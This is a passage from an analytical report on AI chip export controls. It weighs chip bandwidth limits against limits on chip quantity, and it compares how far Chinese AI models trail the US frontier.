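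These forecasts date from October 2025, before the US government began reviewing H200 exports case by case, so none of the scenarios describes 2026 exactly. The Chinese production figure is also uncertain. IFP cites reports that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, while Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50% for its manufacturer, SMIC. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% would double the number of usable chips from the same factory, a much larger gain than removing any plausible bandwidth penalty.

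Counting chips without weighting them by speed can also mislead. Blablová and Rahman estimate that China legally received about one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. If all the Nvidia chips had been H20s, they could have done only as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s.

A national total also has to be divided among developers. According to Blablová and Rahman, the Ascend chips that Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory do about 10²⁸ operations a year, but dozens of Chinese companies compete for them. If 20 companies shared them equally and reached an MFU of 30%, each could do 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, less than a third of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

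### The gap between Chinese and US models in late 2026

Measurements of how far Chinese models trail US ones range from about three to eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest gap, using an index that keeps the same scale over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

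The difference looks larger on another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked twelfth, down from fourth on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis had added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions at the end of October. 祁 considers the new version more realistic and suspects that older benchmarks understated the gap.

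Other estimates cover models from earlier in 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that take many steps.

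| Measure | Chinese models | Gap to the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Analysts disagree partly because they count months differently. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a US model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next US model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. Raschka uses the first US model to match or exceed the score, which tends to make the gap look short. His method put the earlier Kimi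 K3 behind by 95 days at launch, while *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* puts the same model at least four months behind and probably six.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Its gap then grew by one day every day, although neither the model nor its chips changed.

Sources disagree even about how the gap is changing. CAISI sees it widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites independent measurements in which it stays roughly constant. The UK institute found that the gap on cybersecurity tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen during most of 2025.

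### Why the gap doesn't measure the bandwidth penalty

At the combined growth rate, bandwidth would have to slow training by 94% to cause a 93-day gap by itself. The residual penalty for DeepSeek-V3 was probably between zero and 6%, which would account for at most 8 days. Bandwidth could therefore explain only a small part of the gap, unless modern training is much more sensitive to it than DeepSeek-V3's training was.

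Total compute gives a closer match to Epoch AI's seven-month average. IFP put the US advantage in installed AI supercomputers at about fivefold in October 2025, which equals a lead of 7.4 months at the combined rate. But the match may be a coincidence, because the calculation treats each country as one developer and assumes that both have equally good algorithms.

Several other differences affect the gap, and some narrow it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, from capability that derives from the United States. Sources of the second kind include smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning environments, researchers returning from abroad, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They consider distillation especially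 important. It lets a developer reach a given score with less compute of its own, so it could hide a large hardware penalty.

Some Chinese models are also trained on chips without slow links. Smuggled H100s and those that Chinese companies have rented in data centers abroad have full-speed NVLink. An analyst who doesn't know which chips trained a model can't attribute any of its gap to the H800. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Blablová and Rahman's data used Western hardware, so most of the gap in those years can't be due to the weaknesses of Chinese chips either.

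Researchers' skill and companies' priorities can outweigh hardware. Raschka's comparison includes Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model. US export controls don't limit which chips Amazon can buy, yet Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If chip restrictions explained most of the differences between models, Ergo should be closer to the frontier than Kimi.

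祁 adds a cause whose effect could grow over time, recursive self-improvement, in which developers use their best models to build the next ones. A small lead could then become a larger one, whatever its original cause.

### How bandwidth limits could still matter

The low estimates of DeepSeek-V3's penalty come from pre-training on 2,048 chips. Larger clusters are more sensitive to bandwidth. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, halving bandwidth cuts the largest efficient run to one-sixteenth of its size. A run a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3's could therefore have a larger penalty, even though the penalty in 2024 was near zero.

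A comment in the LessWrong discussion *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that the largest models probably need bigger scale-up systems or HBM4, the next generation of stacked memory, because they have too many active parameters to keep sending expert traffic over the scale-out network, as DeepSeek does. This isn't obvious for pre-training, because wider experts do more arithmetic for each byte they receive. The argument is more convincing for text generation, where each token must pass through every layer before the next one can start.

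The exchange times per layer from the worked example for DeepSeek-V3 show how this adds up over 61 layers and 16,000 tokens:

50 GB/s: 121 microseconds × 61 × 16,000 = 118 seconds

900 GB/s: 6.7 microseconds × 61 × 16,000 = 6.5 seconds

One long response therefore spends about two minutes on transfers over the network cards. More chips could generate more responses at once, but they wouldn't make this one finish sooner. This delay matters for reinforcement learning, where an update may have to wait for the longest responses.

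Memory bandwidth has a similar effect on cost. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips to serve users and 60% for training, and memory bandwidth alone limits the speed of serving. If that bandwidth is halved, the same users need 80% of the chips, which leaves 20% for training. Pre-training on those chips also runs 13% slower, as in the earlier example. The developer has lost about 70% of its training compute, worth 10 months at 4.5-fold growth, although the slowdown of each training step is small. (This is an extreme case, since a company could raise prices, serve a smaller model or limit its users instead.)

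Chinese manufacturers may not close the gap in memory bandwidth soon. Blablová and Rahman find that bandwidth has improved by about 24% a year on Chinese chips and 13% on others, and suggest that the next generation could reach parity. But Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and at those rates catching up would take about ten years.

Finally, adapting software takes engineers' time. A remaining slowdown of 6% adds about three days to a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's 54-day pre-training. If writing new communication software delays the start by two weeks, that delay is far longer than the time lost to the slowdown. The first developers to use a restricted chip should lose the most time to this work.

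### Why limits on quantity may matter far more

The argument against bandwidth limits is that developers can design training runs to get around them, but not to make up for missing chips. DeepSeek, for example, chose a model and layout that made little use of fast NVLink. A company with one-tenth as many chips would have to train a smaller model or wait ten times as long.

More chips can also compensate for slow ones. In IFP's scenario with smuggling, China acquires about 443,000 B300-equivalents. If all of them were slowed by 25%, China would need 111,000 more to make up the difference, or 1.6% of US production. So a modest failure of enforcement could cancel out a bandwidth restriction on every chip in the country.

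Limits on quantity even weaken the argument about large clusters. If export controls keep developers from building such clusters, the clusters they do build are rarely large enough for the network to become the bottleneck.

The B30A shows that selling a weaker chip provides little protection without a limit on the number of chips. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster would need twice as many chips as a B300 cluster to match its total processing power and memory bandwidth, but would cost only about 20% more.

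This case looks stronger for pre-training at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, where the NVLink limit probably added very little. But developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning and serving users, where slower memory can reduce output as much as losing a large share of the chips. A limit on memory bandwidth could therefore add a good deal to a limit on the number of chips. It works mainly by making each chip less useful, though, so a buyer who can get more chips can still offset it.

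### Which specifications predict performance

US export rules rely mainly on a chip's peak arithmetic rate, which is easy to check but only partly determines how fast the chip is in practice. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) explored many designs that comply with the rules and estimated how fast they would run language models for users.

Their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt, and 27% faster at decoding, in which it writes the answer. The larger gain in decoding makes sense because decoding depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 limited arithmetic but not memory bandwidth.

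Ning and Wentzlaff then tested how well specifications predict speed. Chips with the same peak arithmetic can perform very differently, so a rule based on that number alone covers a wide range of actual performance. In the best case they found, adding limits on other architectural features made that range 42.4 times narrower, which would shrink a 42-millisecond spread in response times to about 1 millisecond. They also suggest that such rules could spare gaming chips by allowing designs that are good at graphics but inherently slow at AI.

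The study covers inference, so the 42.4 figure doesn't apply to training. Inference has no backward pass, optimizer or gradients to exchange among thousands of chips. Some of the reasoning still applies, because prefill resembles the forward pass in training and reinforcement learning includes a lot of decoding. If decoding takes 72% of the time in a reinforcement learning step, as in one published measurement, increasing decoding speed by 27% shortens the step by about 15%.

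For training, a simple estimate can combine three specifications. The analyst measures what share of a step on the unrestricted chip depends on arithmetic, memory and exposed transfers over the scale-up link, then scales each share by the ratio of the old specification to the new one:

relative time = arithmetic share × (old rate ÷ new rate) + memory share × (old bandwidth ÷ new bandwidth) + link share × (old bandwidth ÷ new bandwidth)

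The table applies this to two hypothetical jobs on an H100. The first spends 75% of its time on arithmetic, 15% on memory and 10% on the link, like a typical pre-training step. The second spends 40% on arithmetic, 50% on memory and 10% on the link, as a job with a lot of generation might.

| Chip | Time relative to H100, from peak arithmetic alone | From all three, pre-training | From all three, much generation |
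|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| H800 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Peak arithmetic is the best single predictor for pre-training, since it correctly ranks the H20 as far slower than the others. But it doesn't show a difference between the H800 and the H200, and it overstates the H20's disadvantage by a factor of two when a job includes much generation. The formula assumes that slower links don't change how much communication overlaps with arithmetic. That assumption fails near the break-even bandwidth, where an analyst needs a simulation or a measured run.
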